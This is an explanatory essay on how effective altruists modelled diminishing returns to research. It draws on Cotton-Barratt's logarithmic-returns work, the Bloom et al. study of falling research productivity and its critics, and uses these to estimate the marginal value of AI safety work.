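# How effective altruists used evidence of falling research productivity to value AI safety work

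## How effective altruists compare problems, and why diminishing returns matter

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Part of this is cause prioritization, which means choosing which problem to work on before choosing a charity or job within it. Malaria, factory farming, nuclear war and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete for the same donors and graduates, so effective altruists ask where one more donor or graduate would achieve the most.

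How much one more person achieves by working on a problem depends on how quickly the gains shrink as more people join in. Since 2014, many effective altruists have assumed that each doubling of the effort on a problem produces about the same amount of progress. They have used that assumption to compare problems and to estimate what one more person achieves by working on AI safety. Economists have meanwhile measured how much research it takes to keep technologies improving, and effective altruists can now compare their assumption with those measurements.

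### Average and marginal value

Cause prioritizers want to know marginal value, the extra good done by one more person or dollar, given what others already spend. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, splits marginal value into three factors that multiply together. Scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Solvability, also called tractability, is the share of the problem that doubling the effort should solve. Neglectedness is how few people or dollars already go to the problem.

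Marginal value is easy to confuse with average value, and people who confuse them can choose the wrong problem to work on. Suppose a health programme with 100 workers saves 1,000 lives a year, an average of 10 per worker, and would save 1,002 with 101 workers. A smaller programme with 20 workers saves 100 lives a year, an average of 5 per worker, and would save 104 with 21 workers. A newcomer who compares averages would join the first programme and save two more lives a year, even though joining the second would save four.

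Taylor (2022) made this mistake in *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions*, dividing a 10% chance that AI safety researchers would avert an otherwise inevitable disaster by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution per researcher, and that a field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success that a field of 1,000 has. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people have a 10% chance and 500 would have had 8%. The second 500 then add only two percentage points in total, or 0.004 points each, compared with the 0.01 that simple division gives. Taylor accepted the point and added a correction to the spreadsheet.

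The objection rests on diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. The usual explanation is that people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which does a lot of good per dollar. Governments and large foundations already pay for it, so a new donor will usually have to fund something less effective.

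Effective altruists also ask what difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it, which they call its counterfactual value. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher who did much of the work on returns to research, pointed out in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014) that somebody will probably solve a solvable research problem sooner or later, so extra work mainly brings the solution forward. For a researcher who helps to find a cure, the counterfactual value may be a few years of earlier treatment, which is worth much less than the cure itself.

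### Logarithmic returns

Knowing that returns diminish does not tell anyone how fast. Logarithmic returns are the special case in which every doubling of effort yields the same gain. If each doubling yields 10 units of progress, the total with *n* workers is

total = constant + 10 × log₂(*n*)

and one more worker adds 10 × log₂((*n* + 1)/*n*), which is very nearly 14.4 divided by *n*. (The 14.4 is 10 divided by the natural logarithm of 2.)

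| Workers already on the problem | Extra workers needed for the next 10 units | Average gain per extra worker over that doubling | Gain from the very next worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.144 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0144 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.00144 |

The values in the last column are higher than those in the column before it because gains also shrink within a doubling. The 101st worker adds 0.144 units, and the 200th adds 0.072. In both columns, the value falls tenfold whenever the workforce grows tenfold. When returns are logarithmic, marginal value is inversely proportional to effort.

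The size of a field therefore greatly affects how much good an extra dollar does there. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on trying to end factory farming. If doubling spending did the same amount of good in both fields, an extra dollar would do more than 1,000 times as much good in factory farming. If returns were constant, so that every worker added the same amount, the size of the field would make no difference.

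The formula has limits that the table does not show. At zero workers the logarithm is minus infinity, so the curve cannot describe the start of a field. The curve also rises forever, although a completely solved problem offers nothing more to gain. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, therefore proposed the claim as a first approximation, for areas with many dissimilar problems and over a reasonable range of resources.

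The estimated marginal value of work on a problem also depends on whether one counts annual effort, the work done this year, or cumulative effort, all the work done to date. If a field has 1,000 workers this year and 5,000 worker-years behind it in total, one more worker-year is a thousandth of the annual effort but only a five-thousandth of the cumulative effort. With the same gain per doubling, the marginal value is therefore five times higher when measured by annual effort. The two measures agree only if the gain per doubling is adjusted to compensate, so writers who take a figure meant for one and apply it to the other will be wrong by a factor of five.

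### The organisations

A handful of closely connected organisations developed and used these ideas.

GiveWell is an American charity evaluator that looks for the organisations that do the most good per dollar, mostly in global health. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell. In the early years the two shared a blog, where GiveWell's *Differential technological development* listed science and global catastrophic risks as Open Philanthropy's priorities.

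80,000 Hours publishes rankings of problems and advises people on which ones to work on. Its name refers to the approximate number of working hours in a career.

The Future of Humanity Institute was a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. It grew from a director and three salaried researchers to about 40 staff, according to Sandberg (2024) in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. The university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and it closed on 16 April 2024. Its Global Priorities Project, run jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism, studied how to set priorities in policy and research, and published most of the early work on logarithmic returns.

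People and money moved between these organizations. 80,000 Hours says its framework was created by Coefficient Giving and developed with help from the institute's staff. Open Philanthropy became the institute's most important funder, with grants that Sandberg puts at £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Because of these ties, when several of them adopt the same assumption about returns, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

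Effective altruists did not assume logarithmic returns everywhere. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Open Philanthropy as thinking of returns to grantmaking "as logarithmic by default". According to the same essay, Open Philanthropy in 2021 modelled the returns to GiveWell's spending as diminishing more slowly. In that model, a tenfold rise in spending reduces marginal value to about 42% of its starting level, compared with 10% under logarithmic returns.

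### AI safety as a small field

AI safety work aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. Technical researchers study how to build systems that reliably do what people intend. Others work on governance, meaning the laws, standards and agreements under which companies and states develop AI. According to Sandberg, the Future of Humanity Institute added governance to its technical work because a technical solution might not be enough; somebody would still have to get safe methods into use.

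Effective altruists care about AI safety mainly because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They therefore measure the field's benefits by how much it lowers the probability of such a catastrophe. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses the microdoom, a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, as its unit. Lowering a risk from 10% to 9.5% averts 5,000 microdooms.

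The field was tiny when they began to estimate its value, and it is still small. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* collected several overlapping counts from around 2018 and 2019:

- 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, since late 2018, and 37 of them worked on the subject full time.
- A review of the research published in 2019 covered about 110 AI researchers.
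- One online directory listed 778 people, many of them inactive or working on other risks.

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) used a September 2025 analysis that counted about 1,100 people working on AI safety, roughly 600 of them in technical work.

With logarithmic returns, the value of adding one person is inversely proportional to the number already working on the problem. Someone who counted the 37 full-time contributors would therefore value the next person 21 times as highly as someone who used the directory's count of 778, even if they agreed on everything else about AI. Similarly, a rise from 110 technical researchers to 600 cuts the marginal value of a technical researcher by a factor of about five and a half, assuming the two counts covered the same sort of people, which is doubtful.

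The case for AI safety therefore depended heavily on the shape of the curve. If returns are logarithmic, each additional person adds a lot when few people work in a field. But the logarithmic rule is least secure for small fields. 80,000 Hours allows that returns might increase at very small scales, and Cotton-Barratt warned that the rule breaks down at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher than it predicts.

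### The order of events

The theory of logarithmic returns came before the best-known study of research productivity, so the Oxford researchers cannot have derived it from that study. Cotton-Barratt said he started with a theoretical model, found that it predicted logarithmic returns, and only then discovered that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had proposed the same law decades earlier. The Oxford posts used data from other sources, such as drug development in the United States, where the number of new drugs approved had grown roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially.

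In the later study, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors looked at chips, crops, medicine and other fields, and found that it takes more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of improvement. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. This is an average over all the researchers, so estimating the marginal value of one more requires a further model. An effective altruist writing after 2017 could cite the study to support the logarithmic rule, but only a writer's own text can show whether they relied on it.

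- **1978.** Rescher's book *Scientific Progress* argues that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially, and infers that returns are logarithmic. A reader on his philosophy later included the argument as a chapter, *The Law of Logarithmic Returns* (2009).
- **July 2014 to February 2015.** Cotton-Barratt gives a talk in Oxford on the returns to research, and a series of posts follows. The first, the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, concerns a single problem that might turn out easy or very hard. It concludes that, in expectation, "a doubling of the resources is equally good regardless of the starting point". Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, dated 4 December, connects this model with the three factors. The Global Priorities Project's copy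 of the post on the "law" for whole fields carries the date 6 February 2015, although Cotton-Barratt had already summarised that post in an overview of 11 December 2014.
- **2015.** The Global Priorities Project puts an AI safety calculator on its website, and *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* introduces it. Users enter the total existential risk from AI, the share of it that doubling the field would avert, and the field's eventual size. The calculator returns the chance that one more career averts a catastrophe.
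- **2017.** 80,000 Hours revises its framework. The current version holds that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically", but 80,000 Hours has edited the text since 2017, so that wording alone does not establish what the revision contained.
- **2017 and 2020.** Bloom and his co-authors circulate their study as a draft in 2017 and publish it in 2020.
- **2022.** Taylor publishes the career estimate described above. The commenter who objected to it suggests, as a working figure, that each doubling of cumulative effort might cut the risk by 5 to 10% of its current level.
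- **April 2026.** Hazem builds a new calculator and takes 5% per doubling as its default, from that comment. In May Hazem adds a note that two figures credited to a group of forecasters were wrong, and endorses the result only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Of all the inputs, Hazem is least confident about the effect of safety research on risk, and writes that "nobody has measured it empirically".

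## What the studies of chips, crops and medicine measured

Nobody has a measure of progress in AI safety, but chip makers count transistors, farmers weigh harvests and governments record deaths. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) used records like these to test whether a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year, and found that in almost every case they could not.

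"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" was meant to settle an argument about economic growth. Many growth models assume that research productivity stays constant, so that permanently doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Charles Jones, one of the paper's four economists, had objected in 1995 that American research had expanded enormously while growth had not sped up. Defenders of the models replied that the extra researchers might have spread out over a growing range of products, with no more people working on each product than before. The four economists had to look at individual products to test that reply.

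*A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, discussed a draft of the study in December 2016, almost two years after the Oxford posts on logarithmic returns. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) published the final version in the *American Economic Review*.

### Counting researchers and ideas

Bloom and colleagues calculated research productivity by dividing growth by the effective number of researchers. They got that number by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, not by counting researchers. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year when these men earn an average of $50,000 has 200 effective researchers, and it still has 200 if both figures double.

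Without this division, research would seem to expand whenever the whole country got richer. Budgets also cover equipment, which a headcount would miss. If a growing industry has to hire less able people, it will presumably pay them less, so they add less to the count. The economists had no good spending figures for individual diseases, so they counted scientific publications about each disease, or only those about clinical trials.

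They measured output differently in each field:

- For the whole economy they used growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that increases in labour and capital do not explain.
- For chips they used Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years. They treated this as steady growth of 35% a year since 1971.
- For crops they used growth in the average yields of American farms, after smoothing out bad weather.
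- For drugs they counted the new ones that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year.

For cancer and heart disease, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates. It multiplied the disease's share of all deaths by the years of life a typical victim loses and by the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. If a disease causes a quarter of deaths, a typical victim loses 10 years and the death rate falls by 2%, the gain is 0.25 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.05 years per person, or 50 years per 1,000 people. For all cancers, the figure peaked at more than 100 years per 1,000 people around 1990 and fell to about 60 in the 2000s.

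The working paper of 2017 gives these results:

| Case | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23 | 41 | 5.3% |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23.0 | 52.2 | 9.9% |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 6.2% |
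| Soybeans, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 7.3% |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6.1 | 11.7 | 6.1% |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 10.6 | 3.8 | 3.4% |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7 | 0.6 (a rise) | a rise of 1.3% |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9 | 5 | 3.5% |
| All cancers, by publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| All cancers, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14.1 | 4.8 | 5.1% |
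| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24.2 | 25.3 | 7.2% |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | 3.8 | 9.2 | 11.1% |

(For cancer trials, the paper's summary table has 5.7% a year, but only 5.1% fits a 4.8-fold fall over 31 years.)

The economists treated the growth of chip density as constant, so the whole 18-fold fall in that row comes from the rise in research spending, and its size depends on whose spending they counted. When they weighted each firm's budget by the share of its patents in semiconductors, the fall was 8-fold. A broader count gave a 26-fold fall, and counting only Intel gave a 347-fold fall. But Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so the last figure mostly reflects its growth from a start-up into a large company.

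The research productivity for cotton fell when only seed research was counted, but rose when research on pesticides and herbicides was included. The fall for the whole economy is more clear-cut, since most of it comes from the 23-fold rise in research. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

Research productivity in medicine both rose and fell. Drug research was one-eleventh as productive in 2007 as in 1970, and then partly recovered. Cancer research became more productive from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then much less productive. In 1985 each publication on a cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. (Marginal Revolution reported these figures as lives rather than years of life, which would be a far larger benefit.) Bloom and colleagues concluded that in some areas ideas may get easier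 to find before they get harder.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" included data on firms to check that its case studies were not unusual. It used sales growth as a loose measure of new ideas and left out any decade in which a firm's sales shrank. Counting all growth below 1% as 1% instead doubled the sample to 986 firms, and research productivity still fell 7.9-fold. Research productivity rose in 12% to 22% of firms, depending on how many decades of data each firm had.

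### From falling productivity to a returns curve

The table shows averages, and someone choosing a problem to work on needs a curve. Bloom and colleagues point out that their findings fit a family of growth models in which

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, S is the research effort each year, and α is a constant. The exponent β sets how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can produce the same percentage growth forever. If β is 1, research productivity halves each time the technology doubles.

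A little algebra turns this into a returns curve. The growth rate of A is (dA/dt)/A, so multiplying both sides by A^β gives

A^(β−1) × dA/dt = α × S

Adding up both sides over time gives

A^β = A₀^β + αβE

where A₀ is the starting level and E is the cumulative effort since the start. Once E is large enough for the starting term to stop mattering, taking logarithms gives

ln A = (1/β) × ln E + constant

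This is the formula for logarithmic returns, except that the total on the left is the logarithm of the technology level, ln A. Each doubling of cumulative effort E adds the same amount to ln A and so multiplies A by the same factor, 2^(1/β). A therefore follows a power law, A ∝ E^(1/β).

To estimate β, Bloom and colleagues divided the rate at which research productivity fell by the rate at which the technology grew. For chips this is 6.8% over 35%, or about 0.2. For the economy it is 5.3% over roughly 1.5%, and the working paper's table has 3.4. The formula then gives the return on one doubling of cumulative effort:

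| Case | β | Doublings of A | A multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 5 | 32 |
| Listed firms, by sales | 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.88 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.32 |
| US economy | 3.4 | 0.29 | 1.23 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 6.3 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 6.8 | 0.15 | 1.11 |
| Corn, seed research only | 7.2 | 0.14 | 1.10 |

Research effort on chips doubled about every ten years and transistor density doubled every two, so density doubled five times for each doubling of effort.

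Chips have the gentlest diminishing returns in the table, even though chip research lost productivity faster than research in the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues explain that productivity fell so fast because the industry expanded its research so fast, which it did because demand for better chips made the expense worthwhile. Judging how steeply returns diminish therefore requires knowing how much the technology improved as well as how fast research productivity fell.

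In the same model, progress can continue as research gets harder, provided that research effort keeps growing. If effort grows at a steady rate, the technology grows at that rate divided by β. *Draft for comment*, an essay posted for feedback, also argues that progress can continue, and that readers outside academic economics have misunderstood the study on this point. On the study's figures, the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

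### Why the study does not supply a single returns rate

Doubling the research effort multiplies the level of the technology by 32 in one field and by 1.10 in another. An effective altruist cannot get a typical figure for solvability from these results. Averaging them would be meaningless because the fields measure different things, such as transistors and bushels.

β depends on the choice of units. Suppose a chip's usefulness rose only as the tenth root of its transistor count. Usefulness would then grow a tenth as fast as density, but research productivity would fall at the same rate as before. β would therefore be 2 instead of 0.2, much closer to its value for the rest of the economy. Anyone applying a β to a decision first has to say how much good a doubling of A does.

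Effective altruists who use these studies also have to decide whether value is proportional to the level of technology, A, or to its logarithm, ln A. If each doubling of A is equally valuable, returns are logarithmic, and a tenfold increase in research effort, E, cuts marginal value to 10% of what it was. If value is proportional to A, the result depends on β. For the economy, where A ∝ E^0.29, tenfold effort cuts marginal value only to about 20%. For chips, where A ∝ E^5, marginal value rises with effort, and the last researchers to join add the most transistors. The same study can therefore support logarithmic returns, more slowly diminishing returns or increasing returns.

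For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted drugs and years of life directly instead of taking growth rates, and they give no β. If approvals arrive at a constant rate while effort grows exponentially, each doubling of effort yields the same number of new drugs, and the logarithmic rule applies to the total number of drugs. The Oxford researchers had pointed to this pattern in drug approvals.

The commenter on Taylor's career estimate assumed that each doubling cuts AI risk by 5 to 10%, and the formula can still be used to convert that assumption into a β. If one treats safety as the inverse of risk, a 5% cut per doubling corresponds to a β of about 13.5, which is far more pessimistic than any case in the table. A 10% cut corresponds to about 6.6, close to the value for wheat. This compares only steepness, since nothing in the study shows that the inverse of risk behaves like a crop yield.

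The study also did not test whether the curve was a power law. Bloom and colleagues calculated each β from two average growth rates, which is enough to fit a power law but not to check it. If the curve is a power law, each doubling of effort should bring the same proportional gain. The cancer data, where productivity rose and then fell, would not fit this pattern, and neither would cotton with crop protection included, where β is −0.9. With a negative β, the formula implies that yields become infinite after a finite amount of research.

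Finally, the study is about research getting harder over time, while a person choosing a career wants to know what one more researcher would add this year. Researchers who work at the same time may duplicate one another's work, and economists allow for this by replacing S with S^λ, where λ is less than one. If λ is 3/4, doubling the researchers in a given year produces only 1.68 times as many ideas, and one more researcher adds three-quarters of the average. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, which assumes that the marginal researcher in any year is as productive as the average one. They noted that economists have no agreed value for λ and that research productivity would still trend downward even if the growth of research effort were halved. This is a fair defence of their conclusion, but a career adviser would still need to find out how productive the marginal researcher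 is.

When λ is 1, progress depends only on cumulative effort, so extra work brings every later advance forward. In a field of 1,000 people, a hundred extra researcher-years initially bring advances forward by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. If the field has doubled in size ten years later, it would do the same amount of work in half the time, so the lead falls to about two and a half weeks.

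### The dispute over what an idea is

The most detailed criticism is *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021), an essay that includes a reply from the four economists. Its main objection is that the result depends on how one defines an idea. Bloom and colleagues assumed that each idea raises chip density by a fixed percentage, which makes research productivity fall 18-fold. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because the number of transistors per chip was growing more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971.

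Guzey and colleagues also found the definitions inconsistent. Crop yields grew in a straight line, as life expectancy did after 1950, yet the economists measured crops by percentage growth and medicine by years gained. If life expectancy is the logarithm of the number of ideas, medical research became 1.2 times more productive between 1975 and 2006. Equitable Growth's brief *Should-Read* agreed that progress gets harder in the specification the economists chose, but it also questioned why that should be the benchmark.

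In their reply, dated 8 September 2021, the economists accepted that ideas have no natural unit. They said they were asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, because exponential growth has raised living standards. They argued that their point is stronger if some technologies grow only linearly while research grows exponentially.

Both sides can be right, because the 18-fold fall and the 64,000-fold rise describe the same chips in different units.

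The reply defends a claim about percentage growth, but it leaves open the main question for a donor choosing between causes, which is whether percentage growth is what matters. Cutting the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth is worth more when the risk is 50% than when it is 1%, so equal percentage changes are not equally valuable.

### Productivity statistics and the count of researchers

Guzey and colleagues also reject TFP as a measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. Recessions and badly allocated capital lower TFP, and free products such as Wikipedia barely count toward it.

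The economists' reply does not address these examples. The objection matters because the case studies alone cannot settle the general question. Bloom said in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down, and that what matters is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. That can be judged only from the figures for the whole economy, which are based on TFP. If true innovation had been twice as fast as TFP growth throughout, research productivity would still have fallen at the same rate, but β would be 1.7 instead of 3.4. Doubling effort would then yield about 0.6 doublings instead of 0.3.

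Guzey and colleagues then showed how four adjustments could reverse the chip result. First, they used the economists' own narrower estimate, an 8-fold rise in researchers. They halved it, supposing that much semiconductor research now concerns other devices, such as solar cells and sensors. They divided the remaining 4-fold rise by 4 in case the most talented engineers had moved into software, and halved the result in case older firms had become slower. That leaves half as many researchers as in 1971.

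Only the first adjustment comes from data, and Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the required number of researchers stayed constant. Their point about talent is harder to dismiss, because the study uses wages to correct for ability. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.22 times the average for male graduates. If pay differs much less than ability, an industry that loses its best people can seem to have kept its research effort. A 4-fold rise in researchers would still mean falling productivity, but each doubling of effort would have yielded about 11 doublings of density instead of 5.

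### Harder ideas or worse institutions

Research productivity could also fall because research organisations work less well than they used to. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that accelerates less than the pressure on the pedal would suggest. The cause could be diminishing returns in the engine, but it could also be a leaking fuel line. Guzey and colleagues suspect structural problems in science. Bloom and colleagues also mention the possibility that established firms now do more "defensive" research to protect their market position.

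The blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up in which Böing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and found the same decline. This makes a purely American cause less likely, but research institutions in several countries could have deteriorated together.

The derivation of the logarithmic curve assumes that research gets harder because earlier researchers have already made the easier discoveries. The chip figures would look the same if growing bureaucracy instead made every chip researcher 6.8% less productive each year, however much anyone had discovered. In that case, returns to effort would not diminish. Twice as many researchers in any year would make twice as much progress, and a new researcher would add as much to a crowded field as to an empty one.

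When research effort and technology both grow steadily, researchers cannot tell whether earlier discoveries or bureaucracy caused productivity to fall, because cumulative effort increases over time. Fields in which research stalled or shrank would be more informative. Productivity there should fall more slowly as the work slows down if earlier discoveries are the cause, but keep falling at the same rate if bureaucracy is.

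## The value of work on one problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt arrived at logarithmic returns without figures on chips, crops or drugs. He asked what people should expect from working on a single unsolved problem when they have almost no idea how hard it is. His examples included building an economical fusion reactor, proving a mathematical conjecture and producing a machine superintelligence. Giving every child a laptop is a different sort of problem, because people can estimate its cost fairly well before they start.

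Cotton-Barratt supposes that each problem has a difficulty, D. Spending brings no benefit until the total reaches D, at which point the problem is completely solved. Returns look logarithmic only beforehand, to someone who does not know D.

### Why ignorance gives a logarithmic curve

Suppose that solving a problem could cost anything from $1 billion to $10 trillion, and that nobody has a reason to favour one order of magnitude (factor of ten) over another. Each of the four orders of magnitude then gets a 25% chance of containing D. Raising total spending from $1 billion to $10 billion buys a 25% chance of success for $9 billion. The next 25% costs $90 billion, the next $900 billion and the last $9 trillion. Each doubling of the total buys the same chance, about 7.5%. In general, if D lies somewhere between x and y,

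chance of success by the time total spending reaches z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Spreading the probability evenly over dollars would put 90% of it above $1 trillion. This expresses confidence that the problem is hard, even though an even spread might seem a more natural way to express ignorance.

As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt counts someone as ignorant enough for this reasoning if they give no tenfold range of difficulty more than a 30% chance. Their beliefs would probably form a smooth hump on a logarithmic scale. He replaces the hump with a box because a box is easy to calculate with. In his illustration, the two differ by little more than a factor of two over the central range.

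Someone who knew nothing about a problem might instead use a Pareto distribution, in which very large difficulties remain fairly likely. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used one in *Predicting AGI* to estimate when researchers would see a clear path to artificial general intelligence. The chance that the next dollar succeeds is then α/z, which is also inversely proportional to the total spent, z. The constant α sets how quickly the probabilities tail off. However, a Pareto distribution implies that the problem is certainly solvable, and Cotton-Barratt thought people would find it easier to judge the width of a box than to choose α.

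### From the box to a marginal value

If people have already spent z without success, they know that D is greater than z. The box model then needs only two more guesses: a larger total, y, and the probability, p, that someone will have solved the problem by the time spending reaches y. Spreading p evenly over the logarithmic scale between z and y gives

k = p / ln(y/z)

chance that the next dollar solves the problem = k/z

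If $100 billion has been spent so far and there is a 50% chance of success by the time the total is 100 times larger, k is 0.5/4.6, or about 0.11. Another $1 billion would then have about a 0.11% chance of solving the problem.

To value this chance, Cotton-Barratt first considered a sole funder deciding whether to spend a dollar on research now or next year. The total spent by the end of next year is the same either way, so spending now gains only a k/z chance of having the solution a year earlier. If a year of having the solution is worth B, spending now is worth kB/z. Waiting earns a year's interest, i. The funder should therefore bring research forward until kB/z falls to i, which happens when z = kB/i. With interest at 3% and k at 1/15, total spending to date should be about twice the annual benefit.

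The expression kB/z has the same three factors as the framework that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours were already using informally. B is the scale of the problem, 1/z is its neglectedness and k is its tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework, and he took the match as some evidence that it was robust. The evidence is weak, because the three factors can always be defined so that their product is the marginal value. The box model's main contribution was to give a reason to expect tractability to stay roughly constant as spending grows, and a way to estimate it.

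### Why tractability varies so little

Someone using the box model has to guess how much more work a problem might need, and that guess could be wrong by a factor of thousands. The logarithm greatly reduces the effect of the error, as these figures for p = 0.5 show:

| Spending needed for a 50% chance, as a multiple of spending so far (y/z) | ln(y/z) | k | Chance of success in the next doubling |
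|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.22 | 15% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.11 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.07 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.04 | 2.5% |

Multiplying y/z by 100,000 reduces k only sixfold. Cotton-Barratt concluded that this part of tractability could rarely change the answer by more than about a factor of ten. Scale and neglectedness can differ between problems by factors of thousands, so they would usually matter more.

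Cotton-Barratt's conclusion covers only problems that are probably solvable and might turn out to be easy. A perpetual motion machine has a tiny p, which makes k tiny too. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but nobody will manage it with a little more money, so current spending has not yet reached the box. For cases like this, he multiplies k by a correction factor, θ, which can be close to zero. Tractability can therefore vary enormously once such problems are included. He relies on people to notice hopeless problems and exclude them before comparing the rest.

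*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post, reaches a similar conclusion. It starts with a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved with one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would have only about a 10% chance of being solved even with a thousandfold increase in resources, while one ten times more tractable would be solved with a single doubling. Most problems worth considering should lie between these extremes. A commenter replied that very neglected problems may be neglected because they are intractable, and gave the example of adaptation to extreme heat, for which they could not find any organisation to fund.

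Under other assumptions, not knowing how hard a problem is can reduce the value of working on it by more. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) uses a model in which effort shifts the odds of success by a fixed proportion, so it changes the probability most when success and failure are equally likely. If someone thinks the true chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, their effort is worth about a twenty-fifth of what it would be if the chance were certainly 50%. In the box model, by contrast, spreading the same probability over twice as many orders of magnitude only halves the value. Forethought does not recommend its model for general use, but the model shows that the small role of tractability depends partly on how one represents ignorance.

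### When other people are paying too

A donor is rarely the only funder. If others would have solved the problem anyway, an extra dollar only brings the solution forward. When the field is spending $5 billion a year at the time of the solution, the dollar brings it forward by one five-billionth of a year and adds that fraction of a year's benefit. Cotton-Barratt adds up this gain over every year in which the solution might arrive, weighting each year by its probability.

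To simplify the sum, he assumes that annual spending, now R(0), has always grown at a steady rate, f, and will continue to do so. The total spent so far is then roughly R(0)/f. The total also grows at rate f, so it moves along the logarithmic scale at a steady pace and the chance of success is the same every year, at k × f. The first year therefore contributes k × f × B/R(0). Each later year contributes a little less, because the budget is larger and a dollar buys less time. Adding up all the years multiplies the first year's contribution by about 1/f, so the growth rate cancels:

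value of an extra dollar = B × p / (R(0) × ln(y/z))

One week later, on 11 December 2014, Cotton-Barratt published this formula for others to use in *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*. (A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation meant to get the order of magnitude right.) His example was fusion, with an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, annual spending of $5 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown 100-fold:

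(0.5 × $1,000 billion) / ($5 billion × 4.6) = about $22 per dollar

He called the estimate of the benefit guesswork. For spending, a quick search found $1.5 billion, which he raised to $5 billion to allow for contributions other than money. Without that adjustment, the answer would be $72. With spending kept at $5 billion, raising y/z from 100 to 10,000 would only halve the answer, to $11. As Cotton-Barratt expected, the guess about how hard fusion is matters less here than the estimate of current spending on it.

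His estimates for anti-ageing research were less stable. The figures he posted made it look slightly less promising than the best direct health interventions, but his estimate in an earlier conference talk was a couple of orders of magnitude better. He supposed that he had been in a more optimistic mood then. The formula can help sort problems that differ by factors of thousands, but it cannot reliably separate two that differ by a factor of ten.

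An extra dollar also frees money for other uses by helping solve the problem sooner. For fusion, this adds about 14 cents to the $22 if growth is 5%, interest is 3% and the freed money is 80% as useful as the donor's own.

### Cumulative and annual effort

The formula for a sole funder divides kB by cumulative spending, z, while the formula for a donor among others divides it by annual spending, R(0). If spending on fusion grows by 5% a year, cumulative spending so far is about $100 billion. A dollar from the sole funder is then worth $1.09, while a dollar from the donor among others is worth $22.

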